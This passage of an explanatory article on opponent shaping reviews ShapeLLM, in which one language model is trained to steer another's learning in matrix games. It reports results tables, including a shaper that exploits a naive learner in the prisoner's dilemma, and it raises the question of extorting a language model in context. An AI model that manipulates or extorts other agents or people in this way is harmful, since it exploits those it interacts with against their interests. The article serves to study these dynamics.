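Against the second opponent, the extortioner earns more by being fair. The opponent loses 0.21 points per round while the extortion lasts, and gets this back only if the extortioner learns. If the extortioner's policy is fixed, the opponent would have done better by always cooperating.

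People do not always resist in the same way. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which extortionate programs outperformed generous ones when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

### ShapeLLM: shaping a language model

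*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tests whether one language model can shape another's learning. Its method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS and Shaper to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers lack the recurrent memory that Shaper uses to carry information between matches, so ShapeLLM puts this information in the prompt.

Both the shaper and a naive learner see the rules and the last pair of moves. The shaper also sees how often each outcome has occurred since the current run began, such as five rounds of mutual defection. The last moves let it react within a match, and the counts carry information from one match to the next. The counts keep the prompt short but omit the order of events.

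Both players learn with PPO, but the shaper updates only after several matches and maximises its return over all of them. It has no access to the opponent's weights.

The October 2025 preprint used one small model, gemma-2-2b-it, for both players. The table gives average points per round after training, with the shaper's first in the last column:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper against a naive learner |
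|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 / 1.00 | 3.96 / 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 / 0.03 | 0.99 / −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.98 / 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 / 1.30 | 3.96 / 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper got almost the maximum of 4 points. The learner could have guaranteed itself 1 point per round by always defecting, but it kept cooperating and got only 0.10. This is worse for the learner than extortion, which leaves the victim better off than refusing would. The shaper exploited a learner that had failed to find its best response, possibly because a learner that nearly always cooperates seldom tries defecting and so gets little evidence that defecting earns more points.

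In the stag hunt, two naive learners both ended up hunting hare in 90% of runs. With a shaper, both players ended up hunting stag in every run, so the same method can help the opponent when the players' interests coincide. The shaper also brought about cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma where its payoff for mutual cooperation was 6 instead of 3. It earned 5.88 and the learner earned 2.86.

A further experiment tested whether the extra information in the prompt was enough alone. One naive learner received the outcome counts for the current match but still maximised its return in that match only. In the prisoner's dilemma, both learners still earned 1 point each, and matching pennies stayed close to even. In chicken, the better-informed learner at first seemed to have an advantage, averaging 2.60 points to 1.38. But when the opponent used different letters for its moves, which changed how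 it initially played, the better-informed learner earned 1 point and its opponent 3. The conference version of *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* reportedly adds the opposite test, in which shaping failed without information from earlier matches, and repeats the main experiment with another small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

### Small games and familiar opponents

ShapeLLM succeeded against learners that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. However, each result comes from a new shaper trained against that learner, with some training settings adjusted for each game and opponent. The results therefore show that the training procedure works against several starting policies, but not that a trained shaper could exploit a learner it had not trained against. Changing the prompt to give the payoffs as a table lowered the shaper's score in the prisoner's dilemma from 3.96 to 3.50.

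The cooperation that Weis and colleagues found also depends on which opponents the agents train against. They used a single mix, half learning networks and half random memory-one players, and tested only the prisoner's dilemma. Random memory-one players cover a wide range of behaviour in that game. In a game like CleanUp-lite, most random policies would neither clean nor pick apples competently, so a designer would have to get varied opponents another way.

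Small matrix games also make inference unusually easy. Each move is plainly cooperative or not, and 100 rounds are enough to estimate a simple opponent's habits. The language models in ShapeLLM could reply only with one letter, so they could not make promises or threats, or lie about their intentions.

Weis and colleagues suggest that their mechanism could extend to large language models, which already learn in context and train on varied data. Their agents were recurrent networks with a memory of 128 numbers. ShapeLLM uses language models, but its opponents learn by updating their weights between matches. Neither experiment tests whether an agent can extort a language model with fixed weights, which can adapt only through what it infers during a conversation.
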